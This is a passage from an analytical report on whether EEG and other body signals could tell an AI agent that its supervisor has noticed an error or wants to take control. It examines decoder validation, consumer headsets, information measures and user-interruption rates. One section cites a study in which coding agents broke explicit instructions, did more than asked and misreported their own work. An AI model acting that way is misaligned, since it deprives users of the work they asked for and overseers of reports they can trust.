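A more basic objection is that the readiness potential may not predict movements well. Researchers usually find it by examining the EEG just before each movement in a recording. This shows how often the signal precedes a movement, but not how often it appears without one, which is what an agent needs to know.

In a made-up example, the accountant supervises an agent for an hour, divided into 1,800 two-second windows, and intervenes 20 times. A slow build-up appears in 18 of the 20 windows just before an intervention and in 178 of the other 1,780. The agent has to predict interventions from the build-ups, but only 18 of the 196 build-ups, or about 9 per cent, come just before one. A researcher who starts from the interventions may overestimate how well the build-up predicts them, because it appears before 90 per cent of them.

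*Predict or classify* (2016) had already warned that aligning recordings to an event can mislead researchers about whether the recordings predict it. Its model of decisions also includes a step at which the brain may still block an intended action. In that case, even perfect detection of the intention would not show whether the person was going to act.

Researchers at Chapman University in California have since tested the objection in a reviewed preprint. Fifteen people watched a slideshow of nature photographs. In half the trials, they pressed a button when they wanted the next picture. In the other half, the picture changed by itself after a delay drawn from that person's waiting times. Participants waited for a new picture in both kinds of trial but moved in only one.

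When the researchers averaged the EEG before button presses, the familiar build-up began 0.5 to 1.1 seconds in advance, depending on how they defined its start. But a decoder that compared the two kinds of trial stayed near chance until about 0.1 seconds before the press. Its AUC reached 0.87 just after the press, so it could recognise a movement already under way.

The researchers then repeated the analysis using the method from earlier studies, which compares the EEG just before a press with an earlier part of the same trial. The decoder now appeared to predict the press between one and two seconds earlier than before. This method also "predicted" movements in simulated noise that contained no information about them. EEG drifts slowly, so two moments a few seconds apart tend to differ whether or not a movement follows.

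An agent can learn very little from the build-up if it is almost as common when people wait without moving as it is before a press. Suppose it appears before 90 per cent of presses and in 85 per cent of similar waits that end without one. If the two outcomes are equally likely beforehand, seeing the build-up raises the probability of a press from 50 to only 51 per cent.

The experiment does not rule out an earlier signal. A few participants' presses were predictable sooner, and individual neurons may carry information that electrodes on the scalp miss. But each participant completed 350 to 1,400 trials, and other decoding methods gave similar results. Participants also knew at the start of each trial whether they would have to press, which should have made the two kinds of trial easier to tell apart.

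The objection weakens some of the evidence from the duel. Its decoder learned to separate the moments before a movement from the moments before a round began, so it could have picked up differences unrelated to the decision to move. It did detect many movements live, without being given their timing. But in most rounds where people pressed despite the red light, the light turned red only after their muscles became active.

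People in these experiments move at an arbitrary moment, with little at stake beyond a point in a game or the next photograph. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments suggesting that the readiness potential found before arbitrary choices is absent before deliberate ones. An accountant who takes over a company's books from an agent normally has a reason, so the signal may be missing before the decisions that the agent most needs to recognise.

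### Disapproving of an automated car

Researchers can study disapproval in someone who is only watching, because it doesn't require movement. In *Detecting unacceptable behavior of an autonomous vehicle using electroencephalography* (2025), Bertheau and Herrmann showed 33 people a simulated automated car waiting to turn left through oncoming traffic. Participants first indicated whether they would use a given gap. The car then turned or waited, and they rated how acceptable its choice was. In half of the 200 trials, the car did the opposite of what they had chosen.

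Participants found the car's behaviour much less acceptable when it went against their choice. Their EEG was also more negative between about 250 and 430 milliseconds after the car revealed its decision. This overlaps in time with the error-related potentials people produce when a machine makes a visible mistake. People whose ratings differed more between the two conditions also tended to show a larger EEG difference at the front of the head (r = 0.47), though not at the centre or back. The later positive wave that Bertheau and Herrmann had expected did not differ between the conditions.

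However, participants chose to turn in about 70 per cent of trials, so the car waited in about 70 per cent of the trials where it did the opposite of what they chose and turned in about 70 per cent of those where it matched their choice. Part of the EEG difference could therefore come from seeing the car wait rather than turn. Comparing matches with mismatches only in trials where the car waited, and then only in those where it turned, would remove this effect.

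The results are also averages over many trials, so they do not show whether a car could detect one passenger's disapproval of one turn. Chavarriaga and colleagues came closer to this with a driving assistant that predicted where the driver would turn. They could detect the brain's response to a single wrong prediction with better than chance accuracy.

Neither result shows that anyone wanted to drive. A passenger may think the car is too timid and still not want to take the wheel. Some participants in the left-turn experiment also rated the car's behaviour as fairly acceptable when it went against their choice, perhaps because it never caused an accident. Such a response might justify an agent explaining its decision or asking the user about it, but it would be weak evidence that the user wants to take over.

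### When taking control means a click or a sentence

No published study appears to have used brain or body signals to measure a person's wish to intervene in a software agent's work. The nearest experiments involve pedals, steering wheels and buttons, where each movement is closely tied to one purpose. A foot moving to the brake nearly always means that the driver wants to slow down, whereas a hand moving to the mouse could have many purposes.

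If the accountant clicks 600 times in an hour and 20 of those clicks are interventions, a detector that predicted every click perfectly but treated each one as an attempt to take control would be wrong about 97 per cent of the time. Typed objections are no easier to detect, because although each keystroke is a movement, the accountant may have decided to object several seconds before the first one, while working out what was wrong and how to put it. Schultze-Kraft notes that readiness potentials also occur before speech, so one might precede a spoken correction, but one would also precede a remark to a colleague.

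Detecting the hand's movement a tenth of a second early would also save little of the roughly seven seconds the accountant takes to object. The agent could instead pause as soon as the accountant moves the mouse or presses a key, which requires no sensors or calibration.

An experiment on the wish to take back control would need to keep the movement the same while changing what it means. People could supervise an agent with three buttons, labelled "Continue", "Fix it" and "Take over", which swap places at random and appear only after the agent has shown its work. Every answer would then need a similar click, and nobody could prepare a movement towards a particular button before the buttons appeared. A decoder that separated "Continue" from the other two might only be detecting disapproval. Evidence that it detected a wish for control would have to come from separating "Take over" from "Fix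 it" when people disliked the agent's work equally in both cases.

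## Do the readings hold for a new person, another day and an ordinary device?

Suppose engineers calibrate a workload decoder on the accountant on Monday morning and report that it is right 80 per cent of the time. If they tested it only on other moments from the same morning, that figure is little evidence of how accurate the decoder would be on Thursday, on a colleague, or with a headband bought online.

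| Source of the test data | What still matches the training data | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments of the same recording | Nearly everything, including the neighbouring seconds | Very little |
| A later part of the same recording | Person, day, electrode positions, task | Use within one sitting |
| The same person on another day | Person, device, task | Use after a single calibration |
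| A person the decoder has never seen | Device, task | Use without personal calibration |
| Another device | Usually the task | Use with equipment people already own |
| Another task | Usually the person and device | Use outside the calibration exercise |

Most studies change the person, day, device or task one at a time. For example, the pilot that ran an arithmetic-trained decoder during a spelling game changed the task but kept the person. When someone buys a headset and starts supervising an agent, all four change at once.

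### How a random split inflates the score

EEG drifts slowly as electrodes warm up, gel dries and people tire. A decoder can exploit this drift even if the mental state it is meant to detect does not affect the recording.

In a made-up example, a participant does easy sums for ten minutes and then hard sums for ten minutes. One feature of the EEG drifts steadily from 0 to 20 over the session for reasons unrelated to the sums, with random noise of standard deviation 2. If the researchers assign moments to training and testing at random, the decoder learns that values above 10 mean hard sums, and it is right about 92 per cent of the time. If the participant returns on another day and does the hard sums first, and the feature drifts the same way, the decoder is right about 8 per cent of the time.

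Many attempts to decode from EEG what people were looking at used a public dataset that showed all the images of one category in a single block. Sven Guenther, Kosmyna and Pattie Maes explain in *Image classification and reconstruction from low-density EEG* (2024) that the decoders mostly learned when each block had occurred. In their own experiment, they shuffled the images after every run and tested the decoders on recordings held back from training. Accuracy averaged 34.4 per cent for 20 categories, compared with the 5 per cent expected from guessing.

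Keeping the data in time order is a partial remedy. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) divides each participant's recording into five parts without shuffling it, so that drift between the parts lowers the decoder's score. But time order doesn't help if an experiment has only one easy block and one hard block, because the effects of difficulty and time can't be separated. Researchers need to run many short blocks in varying order and hold out whole blocks for testing.

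### Another day

From one day to the next, the sensor cap moves a few millimetres, the skin conducts differently and the wearer may have slept badly. Chen and colleagues warn that a decoder calibrated at one time may perform poorly later and need frequent recalibration.

Even a modest shift in a decoder's output can raise the false-alarm rate much more than it lowers overall accuracy. Suppose the output averages +1 under high workload and −1 under low workload, with a standard deviation of 1, and the decoder reports high workload whenever the output is above zero. On Thursday every output rises by 1. If both states are equally common, accuracy falls from 84 to 74 per cent, but the false-alarm rate during easy work rises from 16 to 50 per cent, so the agent would keep slowing down for an accountant who is coping well.

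Engineers can correct some differences between sessions without collecting new labels. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-FM-Compass*, a review and comparison of EEG decoders, describe a method called Euclidean alignment. If *X*ᵢ is one of *n* short stretches of EEG, stored as a table of electrodes by moments, the method computes the average

*R* = (1/*n*) Σ *X*ᵢ*X*ᵢᵀ

and replaces each stretch with *R*^(−1/2)*X*ᵢ. Every session then has the same average signal strength at each electrode and the same average correlations between electrodes. The weakness is that the average also contains the person's state. If the accountant is overloaded for the whole of Thursday's session, alignment may remove part of the difference that the decoder is supposed to detect.

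### A person the decoder has never seen

Scores usually fall when researchers test a decoder on new people, as they did for noticed false words and for the students watching videos.

How much accuracy falls depends on the signal, and sometimes it does not fall. Liu and colleagues compared decoders trained on other people with decoders trained on a small amount of the user's own data. In one dataset, participants imagined one of four movements. A traditional decoder was right 38.2 per cent of the time on new people, but 60.6 per cent when it had fewer than 30 examples of each movement from the person being tested.

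The result reversed for the P300, a positive wave that appears about 300 milliseconds after a rare event a person is watching for. EEGNet, a small neural network, scored 78.4 per cent on new people when trained on other people's recordings, and 69.0 per cent when trained on a tenth of one session from the person being tested. The first version had far more training data, so the gap can't be attributed only to whose recordings were used. Still, it suggests that a large collection of other people's recordings can be more useful than a short calibration. The same may be true for error decoders, because the error-related potential is also a brief response to an event with a known time.

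### Do EEG foundation models help?

An EEG foundation model is a large neural network that developers first train on many unlabelled recordings and then adapt to a particular task. REVE, one of the largest, was trained on about 61,000 hours of EEG from more than 24,000 people. Developers hope that a model trained on this much data will need little or no data from a new user.

In the most common form of pretraining, the software cuts each recording into short patches and hides some of them. The network predicts the hidden patches from the visible ones, and training reduces the average squared difference between prediction and recording. This requires no labels, but Liu and colleagues point out that the network may use much of its capacity to reproduce noise. If training uses raw voltages, missing a 100-microvolt blink adds 400 times as much to the squared difference as missing a 5-microvolt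 response to an error.

Developers then adapt the network with labelled examples. They can freeze it and train only a simple classifier on its output (linear probing), or adjust the whole network (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning was significantly better for nine of the 12 foundation models that Liu and colleagues tested. This is disappointing, because a network that had learned generally useful features should work well when frozen.

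Liu and colleagues also tested eight simpler decoders. The table gives the best score in each group for one dataset of imagined movements and another of P300 responses.

| Task and test | Best simpler decoder | Best fine-tuned general-purpose foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Four imagined movements, new person | 46.8% | 53.0% |
| Four imagined movements, a little of the person's own data | 60.6% | 50.3% |
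| P300, new person | 78.5% | 77.3% |
| P300, a little of the person's own data | 69.0% | 65.5% |

Pretraining helped models recognize imagined movements in new people, but a traditional method with a few minutes of personal calibration did better. Some test datasets had also been part of a model's pretraining data, another form of leakage. When Liu and colleagues excluded those datasets from the rankings, the leading foundation models kept their places.

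*OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to foundation models. Lu and colleagues tested ten on 54 datasets, mostly on people who were not in the training data. After fine-tuning, nine of the ten had a better average rank than EEGNet, and seven beat another common network, EEGConformer. When frozen, only five beat EEGConformer. Larger models did better, whereas Liu and colleagues found no dependable benefit from size. The studies probably disagree partly because Lu and colleagues compared the models with two simpler decoders, while Liu and colleagues used eight, including a traditional method chosen for each dataset.

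*AdaBrain-Bench* (2025) found almost no difference between the best foundation model and the best traditional network in decoding which of two images a person saw. They were right 84.5 and 84.4 per cent of the time, respectively.

#### Errors, workload and vigilance

The results from Lu and colleagues that matter most for supervising an agent are among their weakest. Lu and colleagues used frozen models and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy for each category, so guessing gives 0.5 for two categories and 0.33 for three.

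The ten models detected error-related potentials in new people no better than chance, scoring between 0.48 and 0.53. Two of them, LaBraM and NeuroLM, scored 0.52 and 0.49 even though their pretraining data included reactions to a spelling device's mistakes. These scores show that a general EEG model can't be expected to detect errors without further training. Error responses might still transfer between people, because a frozen network may have discarded a small response that a purpose-built decoder would keep.

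In distinguishing three levels of workload, the best model scored 0.50 on new people. The best score was only 0.36 when the training data included other trials from the people being tested, which should have made the task easier. This suggests that the scores depend heavily on which trials or people were in the test.

When the models had to sort vigilance into three levels, the best score was 0.44. When they estimated it on a continuous scale, most did no better than predicting the average every time. CBraMod did well on many of the tasks that Liu and colleagues chose, but on new people in the same vigilance dataset it had the largest error of any method they tested. The correct answer in that dataset was the proportion of time a person's eyes were closed, which a camera can measure directly.

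A newer approach avoids fine-tuning. *EEG Decoding in Context* (2026) gives labelled examples to TabPFN-2.5, a frozen model built for tables of data, which classifies new recordings by comparing them with those examples. This method matched or exceeded specialised and fine-tuned EEG models on ten datasets. The tasks included mental stress and sleep stages but not error perception or attention to an agent. The method also still needs labelled examples of each state it is meant to detect.

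### An ordinary device

Laboratory caps usually need gel to connect the electrodes to the skin through the hair. Few people would put up with gel for everyday computer work, so consumer headsets tend to use dry electrodes, often on the forehead, where there is no hair in the way.

The Muse, a popular consumer headband, has two electrodes on the forehead and two behind the ears. According to NeuroSkill's *Metrics & Indices Reference*, blinks contaminate the forehead electrodes and jaw clenching contaminates the other two. None of the four sits over the front and middle of the scalp, where the error response is strongest. Having few electrodes is less of a problem if they are in the right place. The image experiment by Guenther, Kosmyna and Maes used a portable system with only eight electrodes, positioned according to earlier research. Setup took less than 15 minutes.

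Dry electrodes also lose contact when the wearer moves. Lu and colleagues simulated this by setting the signals from randomly chosen electrodes to zero. Performance on most tasks declined gradually as more electrodes were removed, and most models were close to chance with 60 or 80 per cent missing. Real contact problems can be worse, because a loose electrode often produces large false signals rather than no signal.

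#### How many seconds of averaging?

Measuring the strength of a brain rhythm with a single electrode takes time, however good the headset is. For a steady random signal recorded for *T* seconds, an estimate of power in a band *B* hertz wide varies by about 1/√(*BT*) of its value. The theta band is 4 hertz wide, so a two-second estimate of its power varies by about 35 per cent even if the person's state stays the same.

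Suppose a decoder uses the ratio of theta to alpha to tell high workload from low, and the two levels are equally common. The table shows how often the best possible guess would be right if high workload raises the ratio by 20 or 50 per cent.

| Seconds averaged | Ratio rises by 20% | Ratio rises by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 67% |
| 10 | 67% | 83% |
| 30 | 77% | 95% |
| 60 | 85% | 99% |

With the smaller change, reaching 80 per cent accuracy takes about 38 seconds. These figures for one electrode are optimistic, because real brain rhythms come in bursts and a consumer headset also picks up muscle noise. Extra electrodes shorten the wait only to the extent that their noise is independent. Half a minute is acceptable for tracking workload but far too long for catching a reaction to the deleted refunds.

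#### Eye and muscle signals

A decoder may keep its accuracy on a cheap headset because it has learned to detect a tense forehead or less frequent blinking instead of brain activity. Such a decoder will fail for someone who concentrates with a relaxed face, or raise a false alarm when the accountant squints at a bright window or talks to a colleague.

Researchers can check whether an EEG decoder relies on eye and muscle activity by training a second decoder on those signals alone. If the second decoder performs as well, the brain signal has added nothing measurable. They can also remove the eye and muscle signals and test again, as Gherman and Zander did in their study of false statements. This check is imperfect because removal can leave some muscle activity behind and take out some brain activity.

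### NeuroSkill: giving the readings to an agent

NeuroSkill, free software described by Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2026), already passes such readings to AI agents. An app cleans and timestamps signals from a wearable device, then uses an EEG foundation model called ZUNA to turn each stretch into a list of numbers. Users can attach labels such as "working" or "writing", and the software searches for earlier moments with similar brain signals. A companion program, NeuroLoop, queries the app and adds the results to a language model's input. When a user types "I'm also tired", for example, NeuroLoop fetches their sleep data before answering.

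An agent can request the user's current state with one command. In an example from Nous Research's *Neuroskill Bci*, a guide for a different agent, the reply includes focus at 0.70, engagement at 0.60 and mood at 0.55. NeuroSkill's reference lists the following inputs to these scores.

| Score | Main ingredients | Evidence the reference cites |
|---|---|---|
| Focus and engagement | Beta ÷ (alpha + theta) at the forehead | Pope and colleagues' flight-deck work, AttentivU |
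| Cognitive load | Theta at the forehead ÷ alpha behind the ears | Research on pilots and drivers |
| Drowsiness | Theta relative to alpha and beta, and slower activity overall | Research on tired drivers |
| Mood | Difference in alpha between the two sides of the forehead | Research on emotion |

Neither the paper nor the reference reports a test of these scores against the states they are named after. Kosmyna and Hauptmann report no participants or accuracy figures. The reference says the software is "validated exclusively" for two Muse models, but the studies it cites for this concern the headband. One checked the Muse's measurements of brain rhythms, but accurate measurements of alpha rhythms don't show that the focus score measures focus. The reference calls all the scores experimental and says they are not validated clinical measurements.

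The formulas also conflict. In the earlier made-up example of an accountant concentrating on a difficult formula, theta rose from 10 to 14 and alpha fell from 10 to 8. If alpha changes in the same way behind the ears, the main ratio in the cognitive-load score rises from 1 to 1.75. The drowsiness score includes the same ratio, measured at the forehead. The focus ratio falls. An agent could conclude from the same change that the accountant is working hard, getting sleepy and losing focus.

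NeuroSkill scores focus by comparing a focus ratio with its recent maximum. Suppose the ratio normally peaks at 0.4, but a frown briefly pushes it to 0.8. While that peak remains in the calculation, the user's best concentration scores only 50 out of 100. The signal-quality check has a similar flaw because it treats alpha as signal and activity at 45 to 50 hertz as noise. If concentration halves alpha power, the quality reading falls by 3 decibels, so a filter that discards poor readings may discard moments of hard thinking.

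Kosmyna and Hauptmann acknowledge that recordings can be noisy and electrodes misplaced, and that the system has no information about periods it failed to record. They also say that foundation models can interpolate between recorded states. An agent can't distinguish these estimates from measurements unless they are labelled.

### What a credible test would report

A test for agent supervision could use the labels NeuroSkill already collects. For example, 30 people might supervise an agent on three days, with a laboratory cap and a consumer headband. Researchers would train the decoder on data from 20 people and test it on the other ten, on a day, with a headband and with a type of spreadsheet that were all absent from the training data. They would score each deletion separately.

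Researchers should report every person's score as well as the mean. According to Chen and colleagues, 15 to 30 per cent of users never gain reliable control of a brain-computer interface, even after extensive training. Passive decoders don't require users to control anything, but they also fail for some people, and a good average doesn't help those users. Researchers should also report accuracy with no calibration, after two minutes of calibration and after ten, and say how long a calibration lasts.

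A decoder can also give no output when the signal is poor, and the results need to include how often this happens. If it gives an output for only 40 of 100 errors that people noticed and recognises 36 of them, it is 90 per cent accurate on those 40 but has missed 64 of the 100. Missing outputs may also be more common just after someone notices an error, because people tend to move, talk and turn their heads then, which is when a headband is most likely to lose the signal.

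## How much information does the signal add, and how early?

A decoder's output helps an agent only if it changes what the agent should expect and arrives before the accountant would have objected anyway. Researchers can measure the information it adds in bits and how much earlier it arrives in seconds. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

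### Bits per selection

Accuracy alone is a poor basis for comparing interfaces, because being right 80 per cent of the time is more impressive with ten options than with two. The usual formula, which Wolpaw and colleagues popularised in 1998, takes the number of options into account. A system that chooses among *N* options with accuracy *P* conveys

*B* = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)]

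bits per selection. The first term is the information in a perfect selection, and the other two subtract what mistakes cost. At 80 per cent accuracy, a choice between two options conveys 0.28 bit and a choice among ten conveys about 2 bits. Dividing by the time per selection gives a rate. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces*, for example, describes a drawing system with ten targets and four seconds per selection, which could convey at most 0.83 bits per second.

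Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026) explain in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* that the formula assumes all options are equally likely and mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones. Real interfaces often break these assumptions. When people spell by watching rows and columns of letters flash, the computer confuses neighbouring rows more often than distant ones, so *Prediction of Auditory and Visual P300 Brain-Computer Interface Aptitude* rejects the formula for such spellers. *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models* shows that if users can delete their mistakes, the formula can also give a higher rate to the slower of two people who end up with the same correct text.

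For an agent, the bigger problem is the assumption that the options are equally likely, because at most moments the user has not noticed a new error.

### Mutual information

Mutual information works for options of any likelihood. It measures how much an observation *Y* reduces the uncertainty about a state *X*:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*),

where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty beforehand and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains. For a state with two possibilities, one of which has probability *q*, the uncertainty is

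*H*₂(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

A hypothetical detector flags 80 per cent of the errors its user notices and wrongly flags 20 per cent of all other actions. The agent takes 1,000 actions, and the accountant notices an error in 50 of them.

| | Noticed error | No noticed error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

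Only 40 of the 230 flags are right, about 17 per cent. Mutual information is the same in both directions, and here it is easier to calculate from the flags. The uncertainty about whether an action is flagged is *H*₂(0.23) = 0.778 bits. If the agent knew whether the accountant had noticed an error, that uncertainty would fall to *H*₂(0.2) = 0.722 bits, since the detector is wrong 20 per cent of the time in either case. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.06 bits per action.

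If half the actions were errors, the same detector would convey 0.28 bit by the usual formula, although its accuracy is 80 per cent in both cases. A detector that never flagged anything would be correct for about 95 per cent of these 1,000 actions but convey no information.

The detector also discards information by reducing its output to yes or no. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) criticises earlier work on error-related potentials for this and argues for keeping the probability. If the decoder's output follows two bell curves of equal width and half the actions are errors, the full output conveys about 0.38 bit, compared with 0.28 for yes or no. The gain is worthwhile and requires no extra hardware, but the signal is still weak.

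### How often do people object to an agent's work?

The assumed 5 per cent is close to some measured rates at which users interrupt coding agents. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rate of 5 per cent for new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, and around 9 per cent for experienced users, who approve fewer individual actions before the agent takes them.

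But a turn contains many actions. The *SWE-chat* collection has about 229,000 user messages and 2 million tool calls (single steps such as editing a file or running a command), or roughly nine calls per message. If each interruption concerned one call, users interrupted only about 0.5 per cent of calls.

Most objections come after the agent has finished. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7 per cent of turns, or 50.2 per cent when interruptions are included. At nine calls per turn, and if each objection concerned a single call, users objected to nearly 6 per cent of calls. The assumed 5 per cent is therefore about right if all objections count, but about ten times too high if only interruptions do.

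*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users rejected 3 per cent of the agent's requests for permission to take a single action, but 39 per cent of the plans it submitted for approval. The table applies the made-up detector to these two additional rates, treating each rejection as an error the user noticed.

| What is counted | Share with an objection | Chance that a flag is right | Information per item |
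|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, interruptions only | 0.5% | 2% | 0.006 bit |
| Requests for permission | 3% | 11% | 0.03 bit |
| The worked example | 5% | 17% | 0.06 bit |
| Turns, interruptions by experienced users | 9% | 28% | 0.10 bit |
| Plans | 39% | 72% | 0.27 bit |
| Turns, all objections | 50% | 80% | 0.28 bit |

The same detector provides over 40 times as much information about a plan as about a single tool call. But it is least needed for plans, because the user is about to click "approve" or "reject" anyway.

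Objections are also an imperfect measure of the errors people notice. When Anthropic had its model Claude classify why users interrupted an agent, 32 per cent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to go on alone. People also notice errors that they let pass or fix without telling the agent.

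People also overlook many errors. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session and replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent blocked it. If blocking is a fair measure of noticing, a detector that catches 80 per cent of noticed errors would catch about 11 per cent of these commands. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than an accountant would about the company's books.

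### Adding evidence, and reading the signal twice

A flag that is right 17 per cent of the time can still be useful alongside other evidence. Odds are the easiest way to combine the flag with that evidence. A flag is four times as likely after a noticed error as after any other action (80 per cent against 20), so it multiplies the odds of an error by four. In the worked example, this raises the odds from 1:19 to 4:19.

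The agent often has better odds to start from. If the accountant has objected to one bulk deletion in five, the odds before any reading are 1 to 4, and a flag makes them even. The agent could calculate the starting odds from its own log, without any sensor.

Gaze can help too. Suppose the accountant's eyes return to the changed cells after 60 per cent of noticed errors and 20 per cent of other actions. Among the 1,000 actions, both the flag and the return of gaze would occur after 24 noticed errors and 38 other actions, so an agent that acted only when both occurred would be right 39 per cent of the time. This assumes that the two cues go wrong independently, which is doubtful because eye movements also show up in EEG.

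The same doubt applies to reading the brain signal twice. Two independent flags would multiply the odds of a noticed error by 16 and be right 46 per cent of the time. But a person frowning at a bright window is probably still frowning half a second later. If half of the second readings repeat the first and the rest are independent, 36 noticed errors and 114 other actions get two flags, and the pair is right only 24 per cent of the time.

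For averages there is a general formula. If the noise in any two of *n* readings has correlation *ρ*, averaging them is worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent readings. At a correlation of 0.3, five readings are worth 2.3, and no number of readings is worth more than 3.3.

Measuring someone's responses to several events helps more than taking extra measurements of their response to one. Blankertz and colleagues report that EEG and gaze together can't reliably show from a single look whether an item matters to someone, and they recommend designing applications that collect evidence over time. A search engine can do this because a user looks at many results. The accountant's agent can do it for something it does repeatedly, such as identifying duplicates, but not for a single deletion.

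### What the accountant can say and the detector can't

"Put those back" identifies both the problem and the remedy, and a flag identifies neither.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find and label 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to a coding agent's work. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38 per cent of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27 per cent and misreported its own work in 23 per cent. An episode could have several labels, and the other four labels covered less common problems, such as faulty code and doing more than the developer asked.

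These call for different repairs. An agent that broke an instruction needs to reread it, while one that misreported its work may have to run the tests it claimed to have run. If each episode had only one label, and the labels kept the same proportions, the label would convey about 2.5 bits. That is nine times what the detector conveys even when half the actions are errors, and the label is only a small part of what a developer types.

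Jayalath and colleagues describe a similar problem in speech interfaces. In their example, a user may want to say any of 1,000 equally likely words. A system that decodes 50 of them perfectly conveys 0.28 bit per intended word, because the user usually wants a word outside those 50. A system that covers all 1,000 but is right half the time conveys 3.98 bits. An error detector is like a system with a very small vocabulary. It can convey that something is wrong, but not an instruction such as "delete the duplicates, but keep anything with a minus sign".

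Typed corrections also remain useful in later tasks. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, built simulated users from the messages in 89 recorded coding sessions. For each session, software extracted what the person had wanted, when each request arose and what would satisfy it, such as a bug fix that did not skip the failing test. The simulated user could then judge an agent that took a different route from the recorded one. An agent told to avoid what the real user had objected to had a 66 per cent win rate against one told to repeat it. The simulated replies were only moderately similar to the real ones, scoring 53 out of 100. Still, nobody could build such a user from a list of flagged moments, because the list would not include the person's reasons.

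The records of typed corrections are incomplete, though. Tang and colleagues excluded cases where a dissatisfied developer quietly rejected the work or fixed it by hand, because the chat logs contain no trace of them. If brain signals can add information, they are most likely to do so by detecting these unspoken objections.

### How early does the signal arrive?

The next table compares the delays for a person who is watching and understands the problem at once. The times for pressing, speaking and typing are rough estimates.

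| Feedback | Time until the agent can respond | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button already under the finger | 0.3 to 0.7 seconds | The person wants it to stop |
| EEG, using the first 0.6 seconds | 0.6 to 0.7 seconds | Something may be wrong |
| Spoken "stop" | 1 to 1.5 seconds | The person wants it to stop |
| Stop button the person must reach with the mouse | 1 to 2 seconds | The person wants it to stop |
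| EEG, using 2 seconds | Just over 2 seconds | Something may be wrong |
| fNIRS | 5 seconds or more | Workload may have changed |
| Typed correction | 7 to 8 seconds | What is wrong |

EEG has no advantage over a stop button when the person's finger is already on it. Some decoders also use longer recordings than the one described earlier. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) trained its decoder on two-second windows from 12 people who watched a robot make mistakes. A live system that needed the whole window would be slower than someone shouting "stop".

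If the accountant presses Escape first and types the correction afterwards, the signal saves much less time. It has a clearer advantage with people who notice something but hesitate, such as a trainee who doubts their own judgement and waits a minute before speaking up, or never does.

The value of a head start depends on what happens during it. In the emergency-braking experiment, the car travelled more than three metres in that time. A robot arm moving at half a metre a second travels 25 centimetres in half a second, enough to hit a hand or knock over a glass.

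A warning that comes half a second earlier rarely matters in software work. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds according to Anthropic, and about 20 seconds in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. Roughly one turn in a thousand lasts longer than 45 to 55 minutes. An early warning could prevent a lot of wasted work in those turns, but few people will watch for an hour, so there will usually be no reaction to detect.

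An early signal would matter most before an action the agent can't undo. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls and judged 0.8 per cent of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Even EEG usually comes too late to stop such an action, because the user sees the mistake only after the email has gone. To give the user time to object, the agent would have to show the email and wait before sending it, and then a click would be fast enough to stop it.

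None of these savings applies to workload readings from a consumer headset, which may need half a minute of averaging.

### Does the brain signal add anything to the other evidence?

Tsai proposes the right test, which is whether the neural signal brings a measurable improvement over voice, eye tracking, clicks, other body sensors and good product design. In the terms used above, the improvement is

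*I*(*X*; *brain*, *other*) − *I*(*X*; *other*).

In the example with gaze, the return of the eyes conveys 0.026 bits by itself, and gaze and EEG together convey 0.079 bits. EEG therefore adds 0.053 bits, nearly all of the 0.056 it conveys alone, because of the assumption that the two cues fail independently. If the EEG decoder had only learned to detect the eyes returning, it would add nothing to the gaze signal.

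Visible reactions are a serious alternative to brain and body signals. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a system that detects a robot's errors by combining the user's speech, facial movements and feedback with the context of the error. It worked live and was faster than the reactive approach used for comparison. *RFM-HRI* (2026) reports that gaze shifts, a tense face, hesitation and changes in speaking rate can distinguish failed interactions with robots from successful ones, though many of the studies are small and each covers a narrow setting. It also describes a dataset of people talking with robots that run on language models, labelled for the robot's errors and for whether the user meant to correct it. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026) sets researchers the task of using such behaviour to anticipate errors before they fully develop.

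People are less likely to react with a facial expression to a spreadsheet than to a robot that drops their food. An accountant working alone may react with no visible change. That would be a good reason to record EEG, but researchers have to show that such reactions occur.

A few studies have measured how much the signal adds, mostly outside agent supervision. Ye et al. (2023), in *Relevance Feedback with Brain Signals*, reordered web search results using the original ranking, the user's clicks and EEG. Brain signals helped more at the start of a search, before the user had clicked on anything. They also helped to identify "bad clicks", where the opened result turns out not to be useful. Adjusting the weights of clicks and brain signals to the situation improved the ranking further.

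With agents too, a brain signal should add the most when the user hasn't acted yet or when their action is misleading, because a click is otherwise good evidence. An accountant's click on "approve" out of habit, while doubting the deletion, is much like a bad click in search. But people judging search results are already looking for something relevant, and participants in error experiments are waiting for errors, whereas an accountant may be only half-watching the agent.

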